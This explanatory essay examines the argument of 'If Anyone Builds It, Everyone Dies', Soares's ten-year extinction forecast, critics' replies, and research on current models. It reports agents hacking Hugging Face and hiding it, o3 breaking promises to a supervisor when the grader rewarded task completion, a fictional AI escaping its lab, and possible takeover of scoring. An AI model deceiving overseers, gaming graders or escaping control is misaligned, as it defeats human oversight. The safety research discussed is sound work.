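# The argument of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and Nate Soares's October 2026 extinction forecast

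## The October 2026 forecast and the book behind it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book about artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI better than the best humans at every mental task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They argue that if anyone builds such a system with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. In October 2026 Soares, who is MIRI's president, added a timeframe, saying he thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left.

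### The exchange with Nicholas Thompson

Soares gave the forecast on *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, a podcast hosted by Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*. Thompson asked whether he thought there was more than a 50% chance that humans would not be around in ten years. "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point," Soares replied, "is how it looks to me." The quotation is from *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026).

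The answer sets a lower bound but no upper one, so 51% and 95% would both fit. It contains no calculation. It also combines two judgements that people often make separately, how soon somebody will build a superintelligence and how likely that machine is to kill everyone once it exists. Someone unsure only about the date could give Thompson the same answer as someone unsure only about the danger.

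His other remarks suggest that he is surer of the danger. He compared his confidence to that of someone sitting down to play chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. He is certain of the result but less certain which piece will deliver checkmate. The comparison concerns what happens once the game has begun, but the ten-year figure also depends on when it begins.

Soares said he doesn't think extinction is inevitable. "I do everything I can to stop this eventuality," he told Thompson. Presumably, his estimate already allows for some chance that governments step in and would be higher without it. He referred to C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay "On Living in an Atomic Age", in which Lewis hoped that if the bomb came, people would be playing tennis and not cowering under desks. Soares would rather they were lobbying their governments for nonproliferation treaties.

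Much of the coverage led instead with Soares's remark that he does not save for retirement. He said he still has a 401(k), a US workplace retirement account, from his time at Google, "but I haven't contributed for a decade". In their headlines, TechSpot (*AI safety expert stops saving for retirement*, 2026) and Tech Times UK (*AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions*, 2026) both attributed the decision to his fear that AI could wipe out humanity within ten years. Wilkins (2026) makes the same link in a hostile article, *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*.

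If Soares last paid into his savings about ten years ago, he stopped in about 2016, some six years before ChatGPT came out. This shows that he has expected trouble for a long time, but it does not explain why he told Thompson that the chance is above 50% for the next ten years in particular. His conviction also cannot have started with the behaviour of the AI models of 2025 and 2026, though he cites that behaviour in support of it.

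### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The interview came when public interest in AI risk was unusually high. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention to AI risk in the following days, which the heads of AI companies added to by calling for a slowdown.

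Anthropic's head of alignment endorsed Coxon's post and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That is the same ten-year window Thompson asked about, but a much lower minimum probability. The commentary *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports the endorsement but criticizes Coxon for naming no project that anyone could shut down, releasing no documents and proposing no law. Coxon did give up his Anthropic shares, which makes his belief look sincere. His post is evidence that some people inside the companies hold this view, but it adds little to the arguments for it. The book states those arguments most fully.

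Coxon contacted Soares a day or two before resigning, and Soares advised him to consider organising his coworkers instead of quitting. "I'm super glad that he ignored my advice," Soares told Thompson. He also took some hope from an incident in July, when about 700 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and in many cases tried to hide their actions. Gioino reports that Soares thinks the incident publicly illustrated parts of his argument without, as far as anyone knows, doing lasting harm. Soares distinguished his worry from the more common one about work, describing himself as "an AI kills all humans guy" and "not really an AI job apocalypse guy."

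### The authors and the book

Soares studied computer science and economics, and worked as an engineer at Microsoft and Google before joining MIRI in 2014. He ran MIRI from 2015 and became its president in 2023. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute and has warned about superintelligence since long before today's AI companies existed. Some of those companies' founders read him closely. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI".

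For years MIRI mainly did technical research on how to make advanced AI behave as intended. In 2014 Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues wrote "Corrigibility", a paper about how to build an AI that does not resist when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. Soares and Yudkowsky trace the phrase "AI alignment problem" to that paper. In 2023 the institute shifted most of its effort to warning policymakers and the public, though it still supports some technical work. Soares explained in 2025 that AI was advancing too quickly for anyone to put adequate safeguards in place.

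The book appeared in September 2025 and has three parts. The first is about how developers produce an AI and why its aims would differ from theirs. The second tells a fictional story of extinction, in which an AI escapes its lab, runs copies of itself on machines that nobody is watching and eventually releases a virus. The third is about what to do. The publisher, Penguin (2025), bills the middle part as "one possible extinction scenario", and Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer it as a prediction. Soares told Thompson that a real escaped AI would probably move faster. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the core argument is all in the book and that their long online supplement is for readers with a particular question or objection.

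In the book's introduction, Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into easy calls and hard calls, a distinction that matters a great deal for the October forecast. It is hard, and often impossible, to predict when something will happen, who will do it and in what order, but it can be easy to predict that something is possible or where a process will end up. If Anyone Builds It's *Why write a book about superhuman AI as an extinction threat?* gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1933 was the first to realise that nuclear chain reactions are possible and so foresaw one turn of history. He could not have predicted from physics alone that the first bombs would fall in 1945. For AI, Yudkowsky and Soares claim a single easy call. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) puts it, losing control is the "default outcome" for anyone who builds superhuman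 AI, and the loss would be grave enough to threaten human survival.

The October forecast is therefore a hard call in the authors' terms. The book's thesis, that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence, has no date. Soares gave Thompson an unconditional forecast with a date. Someone could accept the whole book and still think ten years is far too short, because they doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence so soon or because they expect governments to prevent it.

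The book reached the *New York Times* best-seller list, and reviewers were divided. David Shariatmadari, in *The Guardian*, found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought that anyone who cares about the future should read its arguments. Adam Becker, in *The Atlantic*, called it "tendentious and rambling" and wrote that its authors "fail to make an evidence-based scientific case for their claims". He thought they were earnest but wrong.

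### How developers make an AI

The argument starts from the way companies produce systems such as ChatGPT, so a few technical terms are needed before it makes sense.

A neural network is a very large mathematical function. Text goes in as a list of numbers, the computer multiplies and adds those numbers in many layers, and another list of numbers comes out. The numbers the computer multiplies by are called weights, and a leading model has hundreds of billions or trillions of them. The weights start out random, so the output is noise at first.

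Training turns the noise into something useful. In the first stage the network practises predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. Suppose that the text reads "The capital of France is" and that the network gives the correct next word, "Paris", a probability of 0.20. A formula converts this into a penalty, which is higher the less probability the right word received. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability, here about 1.61. The computer then works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the penalty, and by how much. It moves every weight a tiny distance in the helpful direction:

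new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the penalty)

After one such step, "Paris" might have a probability of 0.21, and the penalty would be about 1.56. The computer repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, over trillions of words, and a network that began with random numbers ends up able to write essays and computer programs.

In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts whole tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. An automatic test, a person or another AI scores each attempt, and the computer adjusts the weights to make what the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers can train a model this way without showing it how to do the task, as long as they have a way to tell good results from bad ones.

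Developers choose the network's design, the training text and the scoring, and they can train the model again if they dislike the result. But they do not set the individual weights, and they mostly cannot tell from the weights why a model behaves as it does. If a chatbot begins to threaten its users because of something in its weights, its developers can change its written instructions or train it further, rather than deleting a faulty line of code, and then test whether the threats stop.

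Alignment is the task of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its makers intend. Either can match without the other. Developers can observe and score behaviour, but they have to infer goals. A chess program has the goal of winning in the sense that it keeps finding moves that lead to a win, whatever its opponent tries. This sense of "goal" is enough for the argument, and it doesn't require feelings or consciousness.

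### The argument in six steps

With these terms in hand, the thesis of the book comes down to a chain:

1. Developers grow AIs and do not design them. Soares's phrase, in Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), is "grown not crafted". Nobody wrote the rules that a trained network follows, so nobody can check or correct them as a programmer checks code.

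2. Training gives an AI goals that nobody chose. On many tasks a system scores better if it keeps steering towards a result when obstacles appear, so training favours systems that do this. The score depends only on what the system does, though, and any goal that leads to high-scoring behaviour will pass.

3. Those goals are alien. Of all the goals that could have produced good scores, the authors expect hardly any to have human welfare at their centre, and they call a match with human values "vanishingly unlikely". They do not predict hatred. The AI would have no particular interest in whether people lived or died.

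4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. People might try to shut it down or build a competitor, and they occupy resources that it could use for its own ends, so the authors expect a conflict. They expect humans to lose it as they lose to the chess program Stockfish, without being able to say beforehand which moves will beat them.

5. There is no second try. Engineers usually learn from the bridge that falls or the rocket that explodes. If a superintelligence with the wrong goals kills everyone, nobody is left to build a corrected version.

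6. So nobody must build it. "The solution is to not build the thing that would kill everybody," Soares said to Thompson, as Tech Times UK quotes him, and he wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI.

The conclusion depends on every earlier step. If ordinary training tends to produce an AI that cares about people, its ability to win a conflict is no great threat. If the first dangerous systems are weak enough for people to catch and retrain, alien goals are a serious engineering problem that humanity survives. The book's critics dispute different steps, and a critic who rejects one may well accept the others.

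The strength of the claim also depends on who is stating it. The title says that everyone dies. The summary by AI Frontiers calls this the "default outcome", which is softer, since people can sometimes avoid a default. Yudkowsky and Soares limit the claim to superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques", so they do not hold that a machine smarter than people must be deadly however it is built. They object to the method, and above all to the idea that rewarding an AI for good behaviour will give it good goals.

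## Why the authors expect training to produce alien goals

Yudkowsky and Soares explain in chapters 2 to 5 why they think rewarding an AI for good behaviour would leave it with goals that nobody wanted. The title of chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", is a fair summary. They argue that training favours systems that steer towards results but does not determine which results those systems come to want. When the AI later becomes more capable and has options it never had in training, its goals lead to outcomes its makers did not intend.

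### How something like wanting appears

Suppose a developer is training a model to repair faulty programs. Sometimes the model gives up at the first error message, and sometimes it reads the message and tries another repair. If giving up early produces a working program in 30 attempts out of 100 and continuing does so in 60, reinforcement learning will strengthen whatever in the weights made the model continue, even if nobody scores persistence or thinks of it. Over thousands of different tasks, the successful attempts are those in which the system met an obstacle and found a way round it. A system with that habit wants things in the limited sense that a chess program wants to win.

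In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that passivity is in tension with usefulness. Companies have retrained AI models to push harder when they were a bit lazy, and developing a new medicine takes more initiative than answering a question. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers could set an AI's temperament precisely. They cite, among other examples, xAI's chatbot Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. But xAI had changed Grok's written instructions, not its training, so the incident is weak evidence about how training affects temperament.

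Persistence at a task also doesn't imply a lasting aim, since a model can work doggedly on a program for an hour and want nothing once the tests pass. In *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the models of mid-2025 were only just beginning to behave as if they wanted things. They guessed that a "giant context-dependent tangle of mechanisms" drove those models. This step of the argument is therefore a forecast that more training, on longer and harder tasks, will turn this tangle into aims that the AI keeps across situations. The scoring argument explains well why an AI would become good at reaching results, but it gives less reason to expect that the AI would care about the same result everywhere.

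### Why the score does not settle the goal

The supplement's main illustration is an AI that learns to paint a barn red. In the online answer introducing it, Yudkowsky and Soares list preferences that could produce the same red barn, such as a liking for smooth arm movements, approving looks from the owner or bright colours. They think a mixture is most likely. Any of these preferences would earn full marks as long as the job is painting this barn, but they would lead to different outcomes if the painter became much more intelligent and could choose its own surroundings.

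The score depends only on what the system does in training. If two sets of weights produce the same outputs on every training task, they get the same score, whatever they would do on other tasks. More training on the same tasks cannot separate them. To do that, somebody has to think of a situation in which they behave differently, include it in training and score it correctly.

Sometimes the scoring even favours a model that seems helpful over one that is. Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, picking the more helpful answer in 990 cases and the more flattering one in the other 10. A model that always gives the more helpful answer matches their choices 990 times, while one that always gives the answer they will prefer matches all 1,000, so training pushes slightly towards the second model. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat real helpfulness and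 the appearance of helpfulness as equally consistent with the training data. If raters make any mistakes of this kind, that assumption understates the problem developers face.

The flatterer has learned exactly what people scored, so the remedy is better scoring. But a barn painter that likes bright colours has learned something else, and its owner would not discover this however carefully they judged red barns. The book's argument depends more on the painter's fault, because developers who notice flattery can change what they reward.

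The authors use squirrels to explain why training might settle on a liking for bright colours instead of the intended goal. A squirrel hoards nuts because it has an urge to, and it plausibly has no idea that the nuts will feed it in winter. A squirrel that stored food as part of a plan to survive and breed would probably do better, since real squirrels seem to lose upwards of 70% of what they hide. But planning takes a brain with concepts such as winter and mating, and the ancestors of squirrels had to survive winters before any such brain existed. A simple urge was much easier for natural selection to produce. The authors argue that gradient descent also tends to strengthen whatever improves behaviour soonest, so they think it fairly likely that a superintelligence would pass through a stage with many shallow drives and keep a jumble of them.

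### From ripe fruit to artificial sweetener

Yudkowsky and Soares's most developed example is the human taste for sugar and fat. They treat it as the outcome of a training run in which natural selection "scored" our ancestors by how many descendants they left. Those who found enough calories left more. An animal that understood nutrition and ate accordingly would have done very well, but it would have needed concepts of health and metabolism, and genes to tie those concepts to its appetite. Linking sweetness to an existing pleasure response was far simpler. The link worked as long as sweet food was ripe fruit or honey and fatty food was meat, and an observer would have concluded that these animals were seeking nourishment.

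Then people invented new foods. Ice cream combines sugar and fat in a way that nothing on the savannah did, and a person who eats only the tastiest things available will now damage their health. Soares made the same point on the podcast Clearer Thinking, using Oreos and Doritos as examples. A small difference during "training" between what humans pursued and what helped them became a big one once they had better technology. Artificial sweeteners show even more clearly that the urge was for the taste itself, because a diet drink is sweet but has almost none of the energy that made sweetness worth seeking.

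Learning about nutrition and evolution has not brought people's desires into line with what evolution selected for. They mostly still want dessert, and few use the technology that would best spread their genes. A man who wanted descendants above all would treat a sperm bank appointment as the chance of a lifetime, yet the authors observe that people are more likely to queue round the block for a video game.

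Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll, which more than 1,500 people answered. It asked whether they would pay one dollar to have a million children born next year each carry one of their chromosomes. About 49% said no. At a price of $10,000, only 30% said yes. The authors equate the offer with having 21,739 children, dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. A child inherits only 23 from each parent, so 43,000 would be nearer. They warn against taking the poll seriously, since the respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter followers and the hypothetical offer came from a "shady superbeing".

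In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares speculate that ChatGPT may be pursuing something as odd as a particular upbeat cadence in its users' replies. As long as its users are people with questions, answering the questions well is a good way to get that cadence. A far more powerful AI might get it more easily from something that produces upbeat replies but isn't a person, much as people get sweetness from artificial sweeteners.

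Human evolution is a single run of one selection process. It proves that selecting hard for a result can produce a mind that does not want that result, which some people would otherwise find hard to believe, but it cannot show how often this happens. The failure is also less complete than it sounds in the retelling. Birth rates have fallen steeply in rich countries, but there are about eight billion humans, and most people still care a lot about having children or about the children they have. The authors would reply that humans have had contraception for only a very short time in evolutionary terms and are nowhere near the limit of their technology.

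### Three claims about the goals

"Alien goals" can mean that nobody chose the goals, that they are strange by human standards, or that they are incompatible with human survival. The book argues for all three claims, which need different premises.

Yudkowsky and Soares need only two facts to show that nobody chose an AI's goals. Developers set scores and do not write goals into the weights, and the scores do not determine the goals. The barn painter example is enough to show this. But a goal that nobody chose can still be good. Parents heavily influence what their children will care about but do not choose it, and most children turn out tolerably kind.

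Training would produce alien goals only if human kindness depends on particulars that AI training lacks. *Human Values Are Contingent* argues that it does. Early humans had to guess what their neighbours were thinking, and each could use their own brain as a template because their neighbours' brains were similar. On this account, natural selection reused the machinery for having feelings to imagine other people's feelings. The separation between the two was imperfect, so people wince when somebody else drops a rock on their toe. A neural network has no human body and did not start out with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself. It can become good at predicting pain without having any reaction that resembles a wince.

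Culture then added its own accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares think, for example, that the Christian belief in equal souls helped end slavery, and that without it nothing else might have played the same part. They would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders such as us, and they think an AI trained on text and artificial problems is much less likely to care than an evolved alien. Nobody can check these estimates, because we have only our own species to study.

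If kindness is an accident of our ancestry, spite and the love of power may be too, which removes some of the usual grounds for fearing AI. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on evolution and advanced AI, points out that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive, so evolved aliens might well share our selfishness and hunger for dominance. Optimists reply that AI does not come from natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this because they expect AI to be indifferent to us, not spiteful.

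The most demanding claim is that almost none of the possible goals include human survival. An AI could have very strange goals and still leave people alone. To rule that out, the argument requires that a superintelligence would push the world a long way towards whatever it likes best. It also requires that flourishing people are hardly ever the most efficient means to some other end, so that people survive only if the AI cares about them specifically. Finally, it requires that the rarity of friendly goals among possible goals is evidence about how likely training is to produce one.

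They defend the claim with examples of AIs whose values almost match ours. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they imagine a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty, which would make everyone repeat the same "best" day forever. They also consider the hope that an AI might care about people just enough to spend a millionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". Such an AI might grant any wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Its other preferences would also interfere with its care for people, just as humans who love nature would still like to eliminate the parasites that eat animals alive.

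Yudkowsky and Soares say these examples are illustrations. Several, such as a boring eternity and a badly run human reserve, are terrible outcomes that people survive. The examples support the view that a wonderful future is a narrow target much better than they support the title's claim that everyone dies.

### Whether training resembles evolution

The philosopher Will MacAskill, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog and Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, have all complained that its authors assert the evolution analogy more than they defend it. Chapter 4 discusses how gradient descent differs from natural selection, and the supplement goes further, so the critics' objections are best compared with what the authors say there.

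The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the analogy compares the wrong things. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) describes one generation of an animal species. The animals are born, learn throughout their lives in many billions of steps, and die, and everything they learned is lost. Natural selection then slightly shifts the balance of traits in the next generation. It changes the genes that set up a brain, but not what that brain has learned, unsupervised, from whatever the animal happened to meet. In AI training, gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that produce the AI's behavior at every step, and developers can stop to look at the results and change the scoring. On this view, training an AI is most like a human childhood, and children fairly often grow up to share their parents' values.

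Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. They agree that gradient descent works on the mind directly, but they suspect that this makes friendliness less likely. The human genome has about three billion bases, or some 750 megabytes of information, much of it repetitive. Natural selection had to build the whole brain within that limit. The genome had no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe, so the compact way to make an ancestor look like a good friend was to make them really be one. A large AI model has far more space. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times as much as the genome. Gradient descent could fill that space with an enormous number of separate habits that together look like friendliness, with no friendly motive behind them.

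This answer is ingenious, and it predicts that more room for detail means less need for sincerity. But the authors offer it only as a suspicion. They also accept that gradient descent has some bias towards simple solutions, and one motive that covers a million situations is simpler than a million habits. The answer depends heavily on how strong this bias is in practice, which we cannot learn from the evolution analogy.

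The reply also does not address half of Pope's objection, which is that developers can correct what they see. That power is limited because developers correct behaviour, so they can fix only the faults that show while someone is looking. Reading goals directly from the weights would avoid this limit. Whether anyone can learn to do that in time is part of the question of getting alignment right on the first try.

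### Breeding for friendliness

In 2022, three years before the book, Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, told Yudkowsky that natural selection was a weak analogy for training and animal breeding a better one, because developers shape training on purpose. He thought that breeding humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely produce both traits, at least within the current range of human abilities. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thought it might not break down until their abilities were very far beyond those of present humans.

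*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a post written in response to the book, uses dogs to develop the idea. Breeders selected wolves for getting along with people in human-made environments, not for leaving as many descendants as possible in every environment. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing a human face triggers a strong oxytocin response in them. Many breeds rarely attack anyone unprompted. The post argues that contraception is therefore a misleading example of a failed training run, because nobody was choosing what to reward. Developers do choose, and they could reward an AI for behaving better than people do. Gradient descent should also be more efficient than breeding, because it adjusts every weight on every example without waiting for a lucky mutation.

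The post acknowledges that this has limits, since superintelligent dogs might love their owners and still replace humanity with better owners who never tire of throwing the ball.

The supplement's comparison of gradient descent with natural selection does not discuss breeding, and neither Yudkowsky nor Soares appears to have answered Christiano on this point directly. A member of MIRI's staff, replying in a personal capacity, gave the example of a tiger, which is bright orange because its prey cannot easily tell orange from green. Selection acted only on what the prey could see, so nothing stopped the coat from becoming conspicuous in other ways. Developers likewise select on the traits they know how to test, and nobody knows which traits their tests miss. Dog breeders had this problem even with a familiar animal and a clear aim, as the pug's flat face came with breathing problems.

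The tiger example shows that careful selection can miss a trait, but not that the missed trait will be deadly or that breeders who keep watching will fail to catch it. Pug breeders could see the breathing problems and carried on. Christiano's claim is also narrower than the one the reply attacks, because he allows that selection could eventually break down and disputes only how soon. If selection works until AIs are well beyond human ability, friendly AIs could help run the next round, but if it fails at about the human level, the comparison barely weakens the book's argument. The dog and tiger examples can't settle when selection would fail, because nobody has bred an animal smarter than its breeder.

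### Learning from human text

Language models learn to predict human writing before they are rewarded for being helpful, so by the time the rewards begin, a model can already represent ideas such as a person's welfare. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* presents this as one of the main advantages of gradient descent over breeding. A dog's genes contain no concept of what a human would want from a companion, and no early human had the concept of genetic fitness, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can give an excellent definition of genetic fitness and a solid list of what people would like in an improved dog. The post adds that later training seems able to connect such concepts to behaviour. For example, some models can recognise that a distressed user holds an irrational belief and will gently try to bring the user back to reality.

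Yudkowsky and Soares answer that knowing what is good is separate from caring about it. They compare a language model to an actress who studies the drunks in a bar until she can imitate any of them, but stays sober herself. They also imagine a person shut in a box who has trillions of hours to learn to predict a conversation between two creatures that have more in common with a jellyfish than with the listener. The person would need intelligence to succeed, but would not have to become either creature. They add that human writing is full of cruelty, and that a model that adopted whatever it read about would care about hell as much as heaven. They cite chatbots that encourage delusions in vulnerable people but can explain, when asked, why this is harmful. The selective breeding post attributes the same behaviour to developers rewarding models for being enjoyable to talk to.

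The actress example shows that predicting text does not by itself give a model human values, but it is less convincing about what happens as training continues. Squirrels evolved a blind urge to store food because they had no concept of winter that selection could use at the time. A language model has the concept of the user's welfare early, and if gradient descent uses whatever is easiest to use, it might build the model's goals from that concept. This is a serious weakness in the comparison with squirrels and taste buds.

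It does not remove the authors' worry, however, because the concept of what the user will approve of is available just as early. In the example of the 1,000 comparisons, that concept also scores a little better. Human text therefore contains both a good goal that training could find and a rival that is easily mistaken for it. Experiments are needed to determine which of them, if either, today's models have learned.

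### How small the target is

Much of the case that friendly goals are a tiny target rests on counting the possible goals. In the supplement's discussion of Claude, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a "default sea of chaotic-seeming possible preferences", almost all of which would mean extinction if a superintelligence optimised them. If training picked from these preferences at random, humanity would almost certainly die out.

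But training does not pick goals at random. There are about 10 to the power of 143 possible strings of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space, and practically all of them are gibberish, yet language models routinely write readable English. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a similar objection to counting arguments in 2024. Vastly more functions fit a set of training examples but fail on new ones than fit both, so counting alone would lead one to expect that neural networks never generalize. They do, in part because gradient descent favours simple functions over complicated ones. Luca Moschella and colleagues found in 2022 that separately trained networks can develop internal representations so similar that, with a suitable encoding, one network can use another's without further training. That fits poorly with the suggestion in chapter 4 that an AI's preferences might be so chaotic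 that a second training run would produce different ones.

Counting alone, then, gives no probability. Yudkowsky and Soares still have a good reply. Developers score text directly, but they score goals only through behaviour, so training penalises a language model for gibberish immediately and for a strange goal only once it leads to strange behaviour. The simplest goal that fits the training data may also be one that no human would have thought of, or would want. To conclude that the goal is "almost certainly unfriendly", they would have to show that simplicity favours unfriendly goals. The supplement gives reasons to suspect this but doesn't prove it.

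The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether the target needs to be so small. His essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions the book's step from alien motivations to doom, arguing that an AI with such motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Suppose an AI has a hundred peculiar drives but also reliably refuses to deceive its developers or take power from them. Its idea of a perfect world might be horrible, but it would not act to bring that world about. Developers would then need to instil only a few firm refusals, which looks easier than instilling all of human morality.

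Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that developers would not need to list every human value if an AI understood "do what we mean" and was motivated to do exactly that. They think people could build such an AI in principle, and they expect that researchers with many decades and unlimited retries would find ways to make the problem more solvable. But they doubt that anyone can do it with today's indirect methods, and they think an AI's willingness to accept correction would be hard to maintain as it became more capable. The refusals Carlsmith describes would have to hold in situations absent from training, when the AI had options that no earlier AI had.

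## What the behaviour of current AI models shows

Researchers can already test parts of the argument about goals by putting an AI in situations where its possible goals would lead to different actions. Simple systems have failed such tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing AI that learned to run to the right, although its developers had rewarded it for collecting a coin. Another system, built to detect pneumonia, learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Unlike these systems, today's language models often know that they are in training, and they can reason about who is scoring them and what the scorer wants.

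### Pleasing the grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, studied whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what its developers intend or to do whatever earns a high score from the grader, the automatic process that scores its attempts. They call a model that aims for a high score a reward-seeker. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeker looks exactly like a model that shares its developers' aims.

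They could have told the model in its instructions that the grader wanted one thing and the user another, but capable models sometimes see through this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated such a conflict as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. A language model wrote thousands of fake memos, news articles and academic papers, about 4,600 for each belief. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader likes one style of code and users like another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. None of the documents described an AI acting on these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers compared them:

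gap = how often the model uses style A when the grader prefers A − how often it uses style A when the grader prefers B

If the two rates were 70% and 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that favoured users would have a negative gap, and one that favoured neither would have a gap of about zero.

The team ran this test on four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved from early to late in a single training run for capability, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gap changed much less when the conflict was between two of those other parties.

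Code style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment using honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

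| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had also broken its promise in nearly nine out of ten attempts before it saw any documents. Its behaviour hardly changed when it learned that the grader wanted the task finished, but it nearly stopped lying when it learned that the grader wanted honesty. It seems to have been acting all along as if finishing the task was what mattered.

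This is good evidence for the weakest of the book's three claims, that training gives an AI goals nobody chose. OpenAI did not set out to make a model whose honesty depends on who is grading it. The result is weaker evidence for the claim that these goals are strange and practically impossible to predict, because the grader's approval is a simple goal and several researchers had named it as a likely one years earlier. A simple goal can still be dangerous. When no grader is present, an AI that seeks reward has no reason to follow its developers' wishes, and a very capable one might try to take over the scoring process.

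The study covers only one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the public never used these versions of o3. Training a model on fake documents may also change more than the belief in question. The researchers checked their method on models they had trained to please one party. The method identified the right party in most cases, but the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

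In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model might only mean that the documents had not worked. It could equally mean that reward-seeking depends on how a company trains its model. If so, the book is wrong to treat the problem as a feature of current methods in general, and companies could learn from whatever Olmo's developers did differently.

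### How a trait spreads when nobody rewards it

Nobody gave o3 points for thinking about its grader. Some recent theoretical work explains how such a habit can become common anyway.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of programming tasks, and in 50 of them its written working includes a guess about what the test will check. Of those 50 attempts, 30 pass, compared with 20 of the other 50. If training makes the model's future attempts resemble the ones that passed, the share that include a guess will rise from 50% to 60%, even though the test doesn't check for guesses, because 30 of the 50 passing attempts included one.

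The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, expresses this in general form. Leaving out a second term, for changes in the trait between one generation and the next, it is:

change in the average trait = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

The covariance measures how much the two vary together. Here it is 0.30 − (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.05. Dividing this by the average reward of 0.50 gives 0.10, the rise of ten percentage points.

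*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. Its simplest experiment uses an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, and the reward depends only on a hidden measure of each action's quality. The experimenters also gave the actions a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. The paper also tests the equation on small language models.

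*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has a similar purpose. It introduces a mathematical framework that splits the change in a trait into the separate training pressures behind it, so that researchers can measure these pressures, which they have mostly argued about in words. If a bad trait is spreading, they want to identify the pressure responsible and remove it, instead of punishing the trait wherever they see it.

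The variety of the training may be one such pressure. A model trained on 10,000 kinds of task would need a different trick for each, whereas working out what the grader checks and then providing it would help with nearly all of them. *Physics of RL* finds, in a toy mathematical model, that sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominant even if the AI starts out very unlikely to reason about reward. Each time that starting probability falls by a factor of ten, the variety has to grow by a roughly constant factor to compensate.

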